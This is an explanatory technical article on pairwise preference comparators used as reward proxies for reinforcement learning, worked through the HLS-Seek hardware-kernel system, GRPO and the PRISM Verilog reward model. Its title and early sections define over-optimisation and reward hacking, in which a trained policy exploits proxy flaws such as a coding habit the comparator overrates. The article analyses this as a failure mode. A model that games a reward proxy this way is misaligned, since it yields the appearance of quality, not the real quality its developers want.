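# Learned preference comparators as reward signals in reinforcement learning, and how such proxies are over-optimised

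## Background: comparisons, group-relative training and hardware quality

A learned preference comparator is a model that takes two candidate answers to the same task and estimates the probability that the first is better. Engineers use comparators to train other models by reinforcement learning, mostly where judging an answer properly is too slow or expensive to do thousands of times. In hardware design, for example, a language model might write four versions of a kernel, a small C++ function meant to become its own circuit rather than run as software on a processor. To learn how fast and how large each circuit would be, an engineer has to run a synthesis tool, and *HLS-Seek* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run takes minutes to hours. Its training takes more than 12,500 update steps with four candidates at each, so over 50,000 candidates need to be judged. Zou, Yu and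 colleagues trained a small model on past synthesis results to predict which of two versions is better, and they use it instead of the tool most of the time.

The language model that writes the kernels is the policy, which assigns probabilities to possible outputs for any prompt. A scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high reward more likely and those with low reward less likely. The true outcome is what the designer actually wants, here a fast and compact circuit, and the reward seldom measures it directly. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the quality that the designer wants. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes learned reward models in general as proxy objectives. In the hardware case, the comparator's verdict is a proxy for the synthesis report, which is itself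 a proxy for the finished chip.

Over-optimisation is training past the point where raising the proxy score also raises true quality. Reward hacking is when this happens because the policy exploits a flaw in the proxy, for instance by adopting a coding habit that the comparator overrates.

### Why comparisons, and how they become scores

When readers rate an answer from 1 to 10, their scores depend on how generous each reader is. Asking which of two answers is better mostly avoids this problem, so much of the data behind chat models consists of a prompt, two candidate outputs and a label for the preferred one, the form set out in *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025). The data collector chooses the prompts and the models that write the candidates, while the judge provides only the label. The label doesn't indicate whether both candidates were excellent or both were terrible.

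Comparisons discard the numbers that a synthesis tool reports, but a learned model has trouble predicting those numbers. Among the designs that Zou and colleagues synthesised, one that GPT-5.1 wrote for a kernel called block_freq finishes in 161 clock cycles, and one that it wrote for portfolio_opt takes more than 23 million. A model that predicts absolute values has to cover that whole range, while a model that compares two designs for the same kernel does not. The tool also reports both a circuit's speed and its use of several kinds of component, and nobody has fixed how many extra components a saved cycle is worth.

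Comparing options may also be easier to learn than scoring each one separately. *Learning to Compare Hardware Designs for High-Level Synthesis* (Bai, Sohrabizadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a hypothesis and introduces CompareXplore, a model that learns to compare designs and predict their performance at the same time. On 8,139 pairs of designs, CompareXplore picked the better one 91.2% of the time, against 88.6% for HARP, an earlier model that predicts performance one design at a time. On 525 single designs, though, its root-mean-square error was larger (0.357 against 0.233), so a model can rank designs better even when it predicts their performance less accurately. The gain in ranking is under three percentage points, and CompareXplore also has an extra network module that picks out the differences between two designs, so the comparative training may not account for all of the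 gain. I think this is modest support for the hypothesis.

Comparisons alone don't give each candidate a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each candidate $i$ has a hidden score $s_i$ and that the probability of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a large lead gives one close to 1. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

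The Bradley-Terry assumption is stronger than it looks, because the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C determine the probability that A beats C. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, so A must beat C with probability of about 0.778. This follows because odds multiply under Bradley-Terry. A's odds against B are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and B's odds against C are 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, so A's odds against C are 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5 ≈ 0.778. Real judges don't have to behave this way. A panel might prefer A to C only 65% of the time, or might prefer C to A, in which case no set of scores reproduces the direction of all three preferences. Zhang and Ranganath point out that nothing about preference data guarantees the assumption, and Lambert treats it as an approximation that often works well.

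### One step of GRPO

The hardware case uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning by the company DeepSeek. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically trains a second network, about the same size as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. An output counts as good only if its reward exceeds this estimate. GRPO saves a lot of memory by dropping the second network. Instead, it samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate.

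A step starts with a prompt, say a description of a matrix multiplication. The policy writes $G$ candidates for it, and these form the group. In the *DeepSeekMath* run $G$ was 64, and in HLS-Seek it is 4. A scoring procedure then gives each candidate a reward $r_i$. (For hardware quality, Zou and colleagues use the candidate's win rate, its average probability of beating the other eligible candidates in the group.) The training code turns the rewards into advantages:

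$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$, which has nothing to do with the logistic function $\sigma$, is their standard deviation. The advantage is a signed number that sets the direction and strength of the update for each candidate. Take four candidates with rewards 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean, is about 0.224. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the update makes the top two candidates more likely and the bottom two less likely. If all four rewards are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to 0 in that case, so the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update.

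*DeepSeekMath* argues briefly that this way of computing advantages suits reward models, because developers usually train them on comparisons between outputs for the same question. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these comparisons don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another, so a reward model could add 5 to every score on one kernel and nothing on the next and still fit its training data equally well. Subtracting the group mean removes any such offset, since every candidate in a group answers the same prompt.

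Next comes the update itself. A candidate is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one after another, and every token in it gets the whole candidate's advantage. A closing brace gets the same push as the line that made the circuit fast. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the group. The training code then computes, for each token of candidate $i$,

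$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

The clip function limits its input to the range $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$, and $D$ is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. The code averages this quantity over the tokens of each candidate and then over the candidates in the group to get the objective. The update adjusts the policy to increase this objective.

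Clipping keeps one batch of samples from moving the policy too far. The ratio $\rho$ starts at 1 because the current policy, before its first update, is the one that generated the group. For a candidate with a positive advantage, raising $\rho$ raises the objective until $\rho$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$, after which further increases have no effect. Zou and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so a token that had probability 0.10 at sampling time is not reinforced further once its probability passes 0.12 (or, if the advantage is negative, not suppressed further once it falls below 0.08). Lambert works through the remaining combinations. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, for example if a token with a positive advantage has become much less likely, the clip does not apply and the update takes full effect.

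Clipping therefore matters only if the policy is updated more than once per batch. The *DeepSeekMath* run made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, whereas HLS-Seek passes over each batch twice. Because $\rho$ returns to 1 with each new batch, clipping does not stop the policy from drifting far over thousands of batches.

The KL penalty deals with the long drift. Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL divergence for short, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

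$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}\right]$$

The formula averages, over outputs sampled from the policy, the logarithm of how much more likely each output is under the policy than under the reference. The result is zero if the two policies agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that were rare under the reference. Computing the average exactly would require going through every possible output, so GRPO estimates it at each token as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the token's reference probability divided by its current one. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, then $x$ is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. The weight $\beta$, which is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.02 in HLS-Seek, then scales this estimate down.

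*DeepSeekMath* describes a KL penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of the reward model in PPO. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term so that it doesn't interfere with the advantages. In both cases the penalty depends only on the policy's distance from the reference policy, so it is the same whether the policy moves towards better circuits or equally far towards circuits that the comparator overrates. Lambert notes that many recent projects on reasoning have dropped the penalty.

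### High-level synthesis and the quality of a circuit

High-level synthesis (HLS) automatically translates C or C++ code into a hardware description. The running case targets a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. Zou and colleagues use Vitis HLS, a tool from the chip maker AMD. According to AMD's *Managing Area and Hardware Resources* (2026), the tool identifies the operations in the code, such as additions, multiplications and array reads, and maps each onto a hardware component.

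The same C code can become many different circuits. A loop that multiplies forty numbers can use one multiplier forty times, or use eight multipliers side by side and finish much sooner on a larger circuit. Programmers guide such choices with pragmas, directives in HLS code that control how the tool builds the hardware. AMD's *Optimizations in Vitis HLS* lists several families of them. An unrolling pragma copies a loop's body so that several iterations can run at once. A pipelining pragma lets the next execution of a task begin before the current one is complete, according to AMD's *Optimizing Techniques and Troubleshooting Tips* (2023). Other pragmas split an array across separate memories.

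The effects of pragmas are hard to predict largely because pragmas interact. Unrolling a loop into eight copies gains little if all eight have to wait for the same memory, so it may help only once the programmer has also split the array. There are also too many combinations to synthesise them all. A kernel with ten places for a pragma and four settings at each has over a million possible versions.

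Quality of results (QoR) is the speed and resource use that the synthesis tool reports for a design. *Cross-Modality Program Representation Learning for Electronic Design Automation with High-Level Synthesis* (2024) uses the same five measures as HLS-Seek, one for speed and four for resources:

- Latency is the number of clock cycles that the circuit needs to produce its output. At the 10-nanosecond clock in HLS-Seek, 514 cycles take 5.14 microseconds.
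- Lookup tables (LUTs) are small tables that store the output for every combination of a few input bits, and most of the general logic on an FPGA consists of them.
- Flip-flops (FFs) hold one bit each from one clock cycle to the next.
- Digital signal processing blocks (DSPs) are ready-made units for arithmetic, above all multiplication.
- Block RAMs (BRAMs) are blocks of memory on the chip itself.

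AMD's *Synthesis Summary* (2026) describes the resource figures in the report as estimates.

With five measures, "better" needs a definition. One design Pareto-dominates another if it is no worse on every measure and better on at least one. Zou and colleagues had several models write a kernel called data_forwarding, among them HLS-Seek and two earlier hardware-code models, SAGE-HLS and one by Gai and colleagues. Lower is better in every column:

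| Model that wrote the design | Latency (cycles) | LUT | FF | DSP | BRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLS-Seek | 514 | 638 | 309 | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE-HLS | 1,024 | 2,715 | 1,025 | 0 | 0 |
| Gai and colleagues | 1,026 | 77 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The HLS-Seek design dominates the SAGE-HLS design because it takes about half the cycles, uses fewer lookup tables and flip-flops, and ties on the other two measures. It is also about twice as fast as the design from Gai and colleagues, but it needs eight times the lookup tables and twelve times the flip-flops, so neither dominates the other. An engineer would choose the smaller design if the chip were nearly full, or the HLS-Seek design if the task had to finish within 600 cycles. Pairs like this are common in hardware design, and anyone who trains a comparator on synthesis results has to decide how to label them.

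## How a comparator is trained from synthesis results

A comparator trains on labelled pairs of kernel versions, but a synthesis report gives five numbers for a single version. To build the training pairs, an engineer generates many versions of each kernel, runs the synthesis tool on all of them, pairs up versions of the same kernel and labels each pair from the two reports. Most of the slow tool runs therefore happen before reinforcement learning begins. The type of model the engineer chooses to train determines whether the comparator's outputs can contradict each other.

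### Three kinds of comparator

Most comparators score each candidate separately and then compare the scores. An encoder, a network that turns text or code into a list of numbers, processes each candidate, and a small output layer called the score head turns that list into a single score. Engineers call this a Siamese design because the same weights process both candidates. It amounts to using a pointwise reward model, which scores one candidate at a time, and subtracting one score from the other. The logistic function then converts the difference into a win probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The chat reward models that Lambert describes work this way, with the score head attached to a language model.

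Swapping the two candidates flips the sign of the difference, which turns a win probability of 0.8 into 0.2, so the order of presentation can't matter. Cycles are also impossible, because if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, A's score would have to be higher than itself. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical models for comparisons, notes that the Bradley-Terry model satisfies a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C with a probability at least as high as either of those two.

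Zou and colleagues chose the Siamese design partly for this guarantee and partly for speed. The guarantee holds as long as the scores are fixed, but in HLS-Seek they vary. The code runs the comparator ten times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time, and computes each win probability from the ten results. If it averages the probabilities instead of the scores, cycles become possible again. Suppose a third of the passes rank the candidates A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, all by wide margins. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with an average probability of about two thirds. The rankings would have to differ greatly between passes for this to happen, so it is probably rare.

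A comparator can also take in both candidates together. CompareXplore, from Bai and colleagues, represents each design as a graph and computes a list of numbers for every node. Two versions of the same kernel differ only in their pragma nodes, so the model subtracts one version's pragma-node numbers from the other's and learns which differences to weight most. A final network combines these weighted differences with a summary of both designs and outputs two numbers, one for each possible winner. Nothing forces the model to give a design the same probability of winning when the order is swapped, so order effects are possible. The training labels introduce a small one by counting the second design as the winner when the two perform equally well.

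The comparator can also produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because it doesn't reduce each design to a single score. When Bai and colleagues rank a shortlist, they run each pair once, in list order, and credit the other design with one minus the result, so any order effect carries over into the ranking. Their usual shortlist of 100 designs takes 4,950 comparisons, while a Siamese comparator would run its encoder 100 times and compare the pairs by subtraction.

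This extra flexibility is useful if the preferences run in cycles. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* explains that this can happen systematically when different aspects of the objects decide different comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes how to build such cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates chat answers on four criteria. Answer A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The resulting datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, show that a judge who switches criteria from pair to pair can produce cycles. They don't measure how often real judges do this, because the researchers picked the criterion for each pair.

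The remaining option is to prompt a language model to act as the judge. Lambert reproduces a prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, with instructions to compare two answers, explain the reasoning and then name a winner or a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction not to let the order of the answers influence the decision, which suggests that order effects occur. An engineer can remove the order effect by running the comparison in both orders and averaging the verdicts, but this doubles the number of model calls. The verdicts can still form cycles, because the model judges each pair separately.

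Researchers disagree about whether such judges are more accurate than models with a score head. Lambert writes that they tend to trail existing reward models on the standard tests. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges that write out their reasoning did better than Bradley-Terry models trained on the same data, but the published results it collects are mixed. It lists two 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, each trained on 237,000 examples. The model that writes out its judgements scores higher on the benchmark RewardBench (86.0 against 81.7), while the model that outputs only a score does better on another benchmark, PPE (67.5 against 62.3).

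These tests measure general-purpose judging, so they provide little evidence about judging circuits. A prompted judge is easy to set up because it needs no synthesis results, but nothing constrains its judgments to match the synthesis tool's output.

### The comparator in HLS-Seek

Zou and colleagues get their variants from design-space exploration, an automated search through a kernel's possible pragma settings. Their software lists the loops and arrays where a pragma could go, then searches the settings by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the untested setting with the highest expected improvement. Synthesising that version gives a new result, which updates the model before the next choice. Some variants may differ in more than their pragmas, because *HLStrans* (2025), one of the datasets HLS-Seek draws on, pairs plain C programs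 with faster versions that include changes to the code itself. A tree search found these versions using feedback from the design tools.

The search covers 1,013 applications, and Zou and colleagues build 398,734 pairs from the variants, pairing only variants of the same application. They discard exact ties and pairs whose relative difference in quality is below 10%, because labels on such close pairs are noisy. The average application contributes about 394 pairs, but 29 variants are enough to make 406. If every application had 29 variants, the whole dataset would contain fewer than 30,000 distinct designs. The actual number would be somewhat higher if the 10% rule removed many pairs.

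The encoder is UniXcoder-base, a small pretrained model for source code. It receives a description of what the kernel should do, followed by the code, with a special marker in front of every pragma line that is meant to help the encoder attend to pragmas. This benefit is plausible but untested, because the paper's ablation study varies only the training method and the source of the reward. The encoder averages its output over all tokens into 768 numbers, and a two-layer score head reduces these to 384 and then to one score.

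Zou and colleagues train the comparator for 20 epochs (passes over the data). Lambert notes that most developers train reward models for only one epoch to avoid overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. He also describes how InstructGPT's developers had people rank four to nine answers per prompt and turned each ranking into pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, and the reward model overfits when developers shuffle them into the dataset as if they were independent. HLS-Seek has far more pairs per application than InstructGPT, an early chat model, had per prompt. Zou and colleagues report almost no gap between training and test accuracy and conclude that the comparator did not overfit, but the strength of this evidence depends on how they chose the test pairs.

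Each pair $(i, j)$ gets one of three targets:

$$y_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ Pareto-dominates } j \\ 0.5 & \text{if neither design dominates and } i \text{ is faster} \\ 0 & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

Applied to the data_forwarding designs from the previous section, the rule gives these targets:

| Shown first | Shown second | Target |
|---|---|---|
| HLS-Seek | SAGE-HLS | 1 |
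| SAGE-HLS | HLS-Seek | 0 |
| HLS-Seek | Gai and colleagues | 0.5 |
| Gai and colleagues | HLS-Seek | 0 |

The targets draw on five measures but never form a cycle. A design gets a target above 0 only if its latency is no higher than the other design's, so all the designs in a cycle would need equal latencies. Each would then have to dominate the next, which is impossible in a cycle. A Siamese comparator can therefore reproduce the direction of every preference in this dataset.

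The rule does not account for the size of a trade-off. On the fgnn_linear kernel, HLS-Seek's design takes 116 cycles and uses 67,419 lookup tables, while GPT-5.1's takes 169 cycles and uses 2,864. HLS-Seek's design would get a target of 0.5 in this comparison, and so would a design that took 116 cycles with only one more lookup table than GPT-5.1's.

### What the comparator learns from a target of 0.5

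The training loss is binary cross-entropy. If the comparator outputs probability $p$ and the target is $y$, the loss is $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p = y$. What the comparator learns from a target of 0.5 depends on the order in which it sees the designs in each pair. On its own, that target would train it to call the pair a tie, but the same two designs get a target of 0 when the slower one comes first.

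Let $p$ be the probability that the faster design wins. If the faster design comes first, the target is 0.5 and the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. If the slower design comes first, the comparator outputs $1-p$, the target is 0 and the loss is $-\log p$, which keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. If both orders appear equally often, the two losses add up to

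$$-\tfrac{3}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\frac{1.5}{p} = \frac{0.5}{1-p}$, so $p = 0.75$. More generally, if the faster design comes first in a fraction $q$ of these pairs, the comparator learns $p = 1 - q/2$. Training therefore treats a fast, large circuit and a slow, small one as equals if the faster design always comes first, but prefers the fast one three times out of four if both orders are equally common.

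This also changes how the comparator ranks designs. Suppose A dominates B, and C is slower than both but smaller than both. The target is 1 for A against B, and 0.5 for A against C and B against C. No set of scores fits all three targets, because the two ties require A and B to have the same score as C, while the first target requires A to score higher than B. If these three pairs are the only data and the faster design always comes first, the loss is smallest when A beats B with probability 0.82, A beats C with probability 0.68 and C beats B with probability 0.68. If both orders appear, the probabilities are about 0.85 for A over B, 0.90 for A over C and 0.60 for B over C. C therefore ranks above B in the first case and below it in the second, even though the circuits are the same.

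Zou and colleagues don't state which order they use. They describe the 0.5 as partial credit, not a calibrated probability. If the better design always came first, the rule would hardly need a target of 0. They also report 99.42% accuracy on latency-only comparisons. If this is the share of pairs in which the faster design gets the higher score, a comparator that had learned ties would be very unlikely to reach it. But they also refer to "dominance and latency variants", which might mean that they trained two separate comparators. The 0.75 reading seems only somewhat more likely to me.

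The training loss on these pairs could settle the question. The lowest possible average is 0.693 if the faster design always comes first and 0.562 if both orders appear equally often. (Zou and colleagues also add a consistency term with half the weight of the pairwise loss, which these calculations leave out.)

### Labels from a summed gain

An engineer can avoid partial credit by first combining the measures into one number. Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, do this for circuits written in Verilog, a language that describes hardware directly and so skips the translation from C. Their system has a language model rewrite a Verilog module, and a learned reward model helps to choose which rewrites deserve a run of the synthesis tool. They measure area $A$, power $P$ and delay $D$, the time that a signal needs to get through the circuit's slowest path. With a subscript 0 for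 the original module, the utility of a rewrite is

$$U = \frac{A_0 - A}{A_0} + \frac{P_0 - P}{P_0} + \frac{D_0 - D}{D_0}$$

For an arithmetic unit in their benchmark, the rewrite that PRISM found cuts area by about 10%, power by 39% and delay by 9%, so its utility is about 0.58. To train the reward model, Abdollahi and colleagues pair rewrites of the same module and label the one with the higher utility as the winner. They then fit the scores $R$ with a logistic ranking loss:

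$$-\log \sigma\big(R_{\text{winner}} - R_{\text{loser}}\big)$$

This is the standard Bradley-Terry loss, and the HLS-Seek loss reduces to it when the target is 1. If one design dominates another on these three measures, it also has the higher utility, so the two labelling rules differ only on trade-offs. In PRISM, a reduction of one percentage point in area counts as much as the same reduction in delay. A rewrite that cuts delay by 30% and adds 20% to area has a utility of 0.10, so it ranks above one that cuts all three measures by 3%, which has a utility of 0.09.

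The formula also penalises large increases heavily, since a tenfold increase in a measure subtracts 9 from the score, while a reduction can never add more than 1. For the fgnn_linear designs, with GPT-5.1's version as the baseline, a sum of this kind would add 0.31 for the lower latency of HLS-Seek's version and subtract about 22.5 for its lookup tables alone, so that version would score far below the baseline. The HLS-Seek rule rates the same design as either equal or better. Which result is better depends on how much room there is on the chip. But the trade-off between measures is at least explicit in PRISM's formula, whereas in HLS-Seek it depends partly on the order of the pairs.

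PRISM's labels still don't record the size of the utility gap, so gaps of 0.5 and 0.01 produce the same label. Lambert describes a fix that Meta used for Llama 2. The loss subtracts a margin from the score difference, so the reward model has to score clear winners further above the losers. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale.

### What the accuracy figures measure

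HLS-Seek's comparator correctly predicts dominance on 99.53% of its test pairs and latency alone on 99.42%. CompareXplore reached 91.2% on its own pairs. The two figures come from different datasets, and accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. On one subset of 174 pairs, CompareXplore's accuracy was only 81.6%. Zou and colleagues attribute part of their result to an easier task, because their labels create clear margins between better and worse designs. Dropping pairs that differ by less than 10% also removes the hardest cases. But during reinforcement learning, the comparator has to rank four candidates that the same policy wrote for the same prompt, and some of these could easily be within 10% of each other.

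The way Zou and colleagues separated the test pairs from the training pairs also matters, but they don't explain it. Suppose they held out a random tenth of the pairs. With 29 versions of a kernel, each version appears in 28 pairs, about 25 of which would be in the training set. A comparator that had only memorised a score for every design could then do very well on the test, and the gap between training and test accuracy would be small even if the comparator had overfitted badly. Holding out whole designs would be a fairer test, and holding out whole applications would be a harder one still.

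Zou and colleagues check for leakage by fingerprinting every record, after removing comments and spacing, and find no overlap between the policy's training data and the benchmarks used to evaluate it. This check doesn't show whether the comparator's test set shares applications with its training set. They say that the comparator only needs to serve the 1,013 applications used in reinforcement learning, so they may well have thought it unnecessary to keep the applications in those two sets separate. This is reasonable for their purpose, since the comparator never has to judge an unfamiliar application during reinforcement learning, although it does have to judge unfamiliar designs.

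The policy may produce designs quite unlike those the comparator was trained on. The comparator learned from variants that a search produced, mostly by changing pragmas, while the policy writes the whole kernel. In Zou and colleagues' case study of gemver, a matrix-vector kernel, the trained policy replaced a single running total with an array of forty and split one loop into two. They present this as something the policy discovered through reinforcement learning, so the comparator had to reward a kind of change that may have been rare in its training pairs. Early in training, the comparator's uncertainty estimate flagged over 55% of the policy's candidates as too unfamiliar to score without real synthesis.

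PRISM's training data is closer to what its reward model later has to rank. Abdollahi and colleagues started with about 11,000 Verilog modules, had GPT-4.0 write several variants of each and kept those that still passed their tests. GPT-4.0 also writes the candidates in use, and it is not trained against the reward model, so its outputs don't shift in response to the scores. They split the data by module, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, but they report no pair accuracy to compare with HLS-Seek's 99.53%.

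A more informative test of HLS-Seek's comparator would synthesise pairs of the policy's own candidates at several points during training and count how often the comparator picked the better one. The system already synthesises some of these candidates, but only those with uncertain scores. The test would also need candidates with confident scores, because the comparator's errors on those enter the reward unchecked.

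## From pairwise probabilities to one reward per candidate

GRPO needs one reward per candidate, but a comparator produces one probability per pair. A group of four candidates contains six pairs, so the training code has to turn six probabilities into four rewards. Zou and colleagues do this with a round robin, which compares each candidate once with every other.

### The round-robin rule

A candidate's reward for hardware quality is its average probability of beating the others. Only candidates that pass their functional tests take part. If $E$ is the set of these eligible candidates, $n$ is their number and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that candidate $i$ beats candidate $j$, the reward is

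$$r_q(i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \in E,\ j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

Suppose the policy writes four working versions of a kernel, and the comparator gives them scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. A leads B by 0.5, so it beats B with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

| Candidate (score) | against A | against B | against C | against D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | – | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
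| B (0.5) | 0.378 | – | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.606 |
| C (0) | 0.269 | 0.378 | – | 0.731 | 0.459 |
| D (−1) | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.269 | – | 0.190 |

The four rewards average 0.5 whatever the scores, because the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1. Win rates therefore can't show whether the policy is getting better. If a later version of the policy wrote four circuits that were all twice as fast, their rewards would still average 0.5.

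In HLS-Seek, the hardware-quality reward, computed by round robin, rises from about 0.2 to about 0.5 during training. Zou and colleagues take this as continuous improvement in hardware quality, but unless they compared the candidates with a fixed set of opponents, it mostly shows that more of the code passed its tests. Any group in which all four candidates work averages 0.5, however slow the circuits are. If failed candidates count as 0, a group averages 0.375 with one failure and 0.25 with two. The paper's synthesis results on benchmark kernels don't have this problem.

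The rule excludes failed candidates because the comparator learned only about speed and size, so a candidate that quickly computes the wrong answer might beat all the others. Excluding a candidate changes the rewards of the rest. If D fails its tests, A, B and C get rewards of 0.677, 0.5 and 0.323. A's reward drops from 0.745, even though A hasn't changed, because it no longer includes the comparison with D, which A was most likely to win.

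If only one candidate in a group passes, the formula divides by zero, and Zou and colleagues set the reward to 1.0. A slow, oversized circuit can therefore get a higher quality reward than A gets for beating three working candidates. Such groups are probably not rare. Before reinforcement learning, 66.7% of the policy's attempts pass their tests on held-out kernels from ForgeHLS, one of the datasets behind HLS-Seek. If every candidate passed with a probability of two thirds, about 10% of groups would have exactly one working candidate and only 20% would have four. On a hard kernel where a fifth of attempts succeed, 41% of groups would have exactly one. The comparator doesn't affect the rewards in those groups, so they train the policy only to write code that works.

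The win rate is one of four parts of the total reward:

$$r(i) = \lambda_f r_f(i) + \lambda_{\text{comp}} r_{\text{comp}}(i) + \lambda_c r_c(i) + \lambda_q r_q(i)$$

The format reward $r_f$ is 1 if the output contains reasoning followed by final code, each inside the required markers, and 0 otherwise. The compilation reward $r_{\text{comp}}$ is 1 if an ordinary C compiler accepts the code. This step also checks whether the code requests memory while it runs, because the synthesis tool can't turn such code into a circuit. The correctness reward $r_c$ is 1 only if the code passes every test. Zou and colleagues don't state the weights. With all four set to 1, the candidates in the example score 3.745, 3.606, 3.459 and 3.190, while a well-formatted candidate that compiles but fails a test scores 2. Since a win rate can't fall below 0, a working candidate always ranks above a failed one with the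 same format.

### Counting wins instead of averaging probabilities

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator with a round robin over eight images per prompt, but records only which image wins each comparison. An image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. For the four kernels, this hard win rate gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, whereas the soft version gave 0.745, 0.606, 0.459 and 0.190.

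Hard win rates don't reflect how close the comparisons were. Four kernels with scores of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would also get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, whereas their soft win rates would all lie between 0.495 and 0.505. Wang and colleagues want the wider spread because it separates images that a pointwise reward model would score almost identically. But it also means that the best and worst of four nearly equal kernels get rewards as far apart as those of an excellent kernel and a terrible one.

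For HLS-Seek, hard counting would also erase the partial credit in the labels. Suppose the comparator has learned to give a faster but larger design a 75% chance of winning, and a design that dominates its rival a chance close to 100%. In a group with two working candidates, the soft rule gives the first design 0.75 and the second almost 1, while the hard rule gives either design 1. The two rules converge if the comparator is very confident. Multiplying the four example scores by ten gives soft win rates of about 0.998, 0.667, 0.336 and 0.000. A comparator that trains for 20 epochs on pairs with clear margins may well produce scores this far apart, so HLS-Seek's rewards could be closer to hard counts than the formula suggests.

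Both rules have counterparts in social choice, the theory of how to combine votes. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of voters who prefer $i$ to $j$, the soft win rate is the Borda score divided by the highest possible score. The hard win rate corresponds to Copeland's method, which holds a majority vote between each pair of options and counts each option's wins.

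Borda and Copeland can choose different winners. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, so its hard win rate is 1 and B's is 0.5, and Copeland chooses A. But B beats C by five votes to none, so its soft win rate is 0.7 to A's 0.6, and Borda chooses B. If C drops out, A's soft win rate stays at 0.6 but B's falls to 0.4. With preferences like these, a policy rewarded by soft win rate would learn to prefer B if C passes its tests and A if C fails.

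### What the conversion adds for a Bradley-Terry comparator

Such a reversal can't happen with a Bradley-Terry comparator whose scores are fixed. Take any two candidates $i$ and $k$ where $i$ has the higher score. Against any third candidate $j$, $i$ has the better chance, because the logistic function always increases:

$$\sigma(s_i - s_j) > \sigma(s_k - s_j)$$

When $i$ is compared with $k$, $i$ wins with probability above 0.5 and $k$ with probability below 0.5. Every term in $i$'s average is therefore larger than the matching term in $k$'s, so $i$ gets the higher reward. Both soft and hard win rates rank the candidates in the same order as their scores, whichever other candidates are in the group.

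The round robin therefore adds no information about quality. The score gaps determine the soft win rates, and the full set of soft win rates is enough to recover the gaps. Errors in the scores also carry over to the rewards. If the comparator overrates a coding habit in D and scores D at 2 instead of −1, D's reward rises from 0.19 to 0.81 and A's falls to 0.54. The comparator makes pairwise comparisons during its own training, but in reinforcement learning it scores each candidate separately. GRPO could use those scores as rewards just as easily, even though Zou and colleagues describe pairwise comparison as directly aligned with GRPO's relative advantages.

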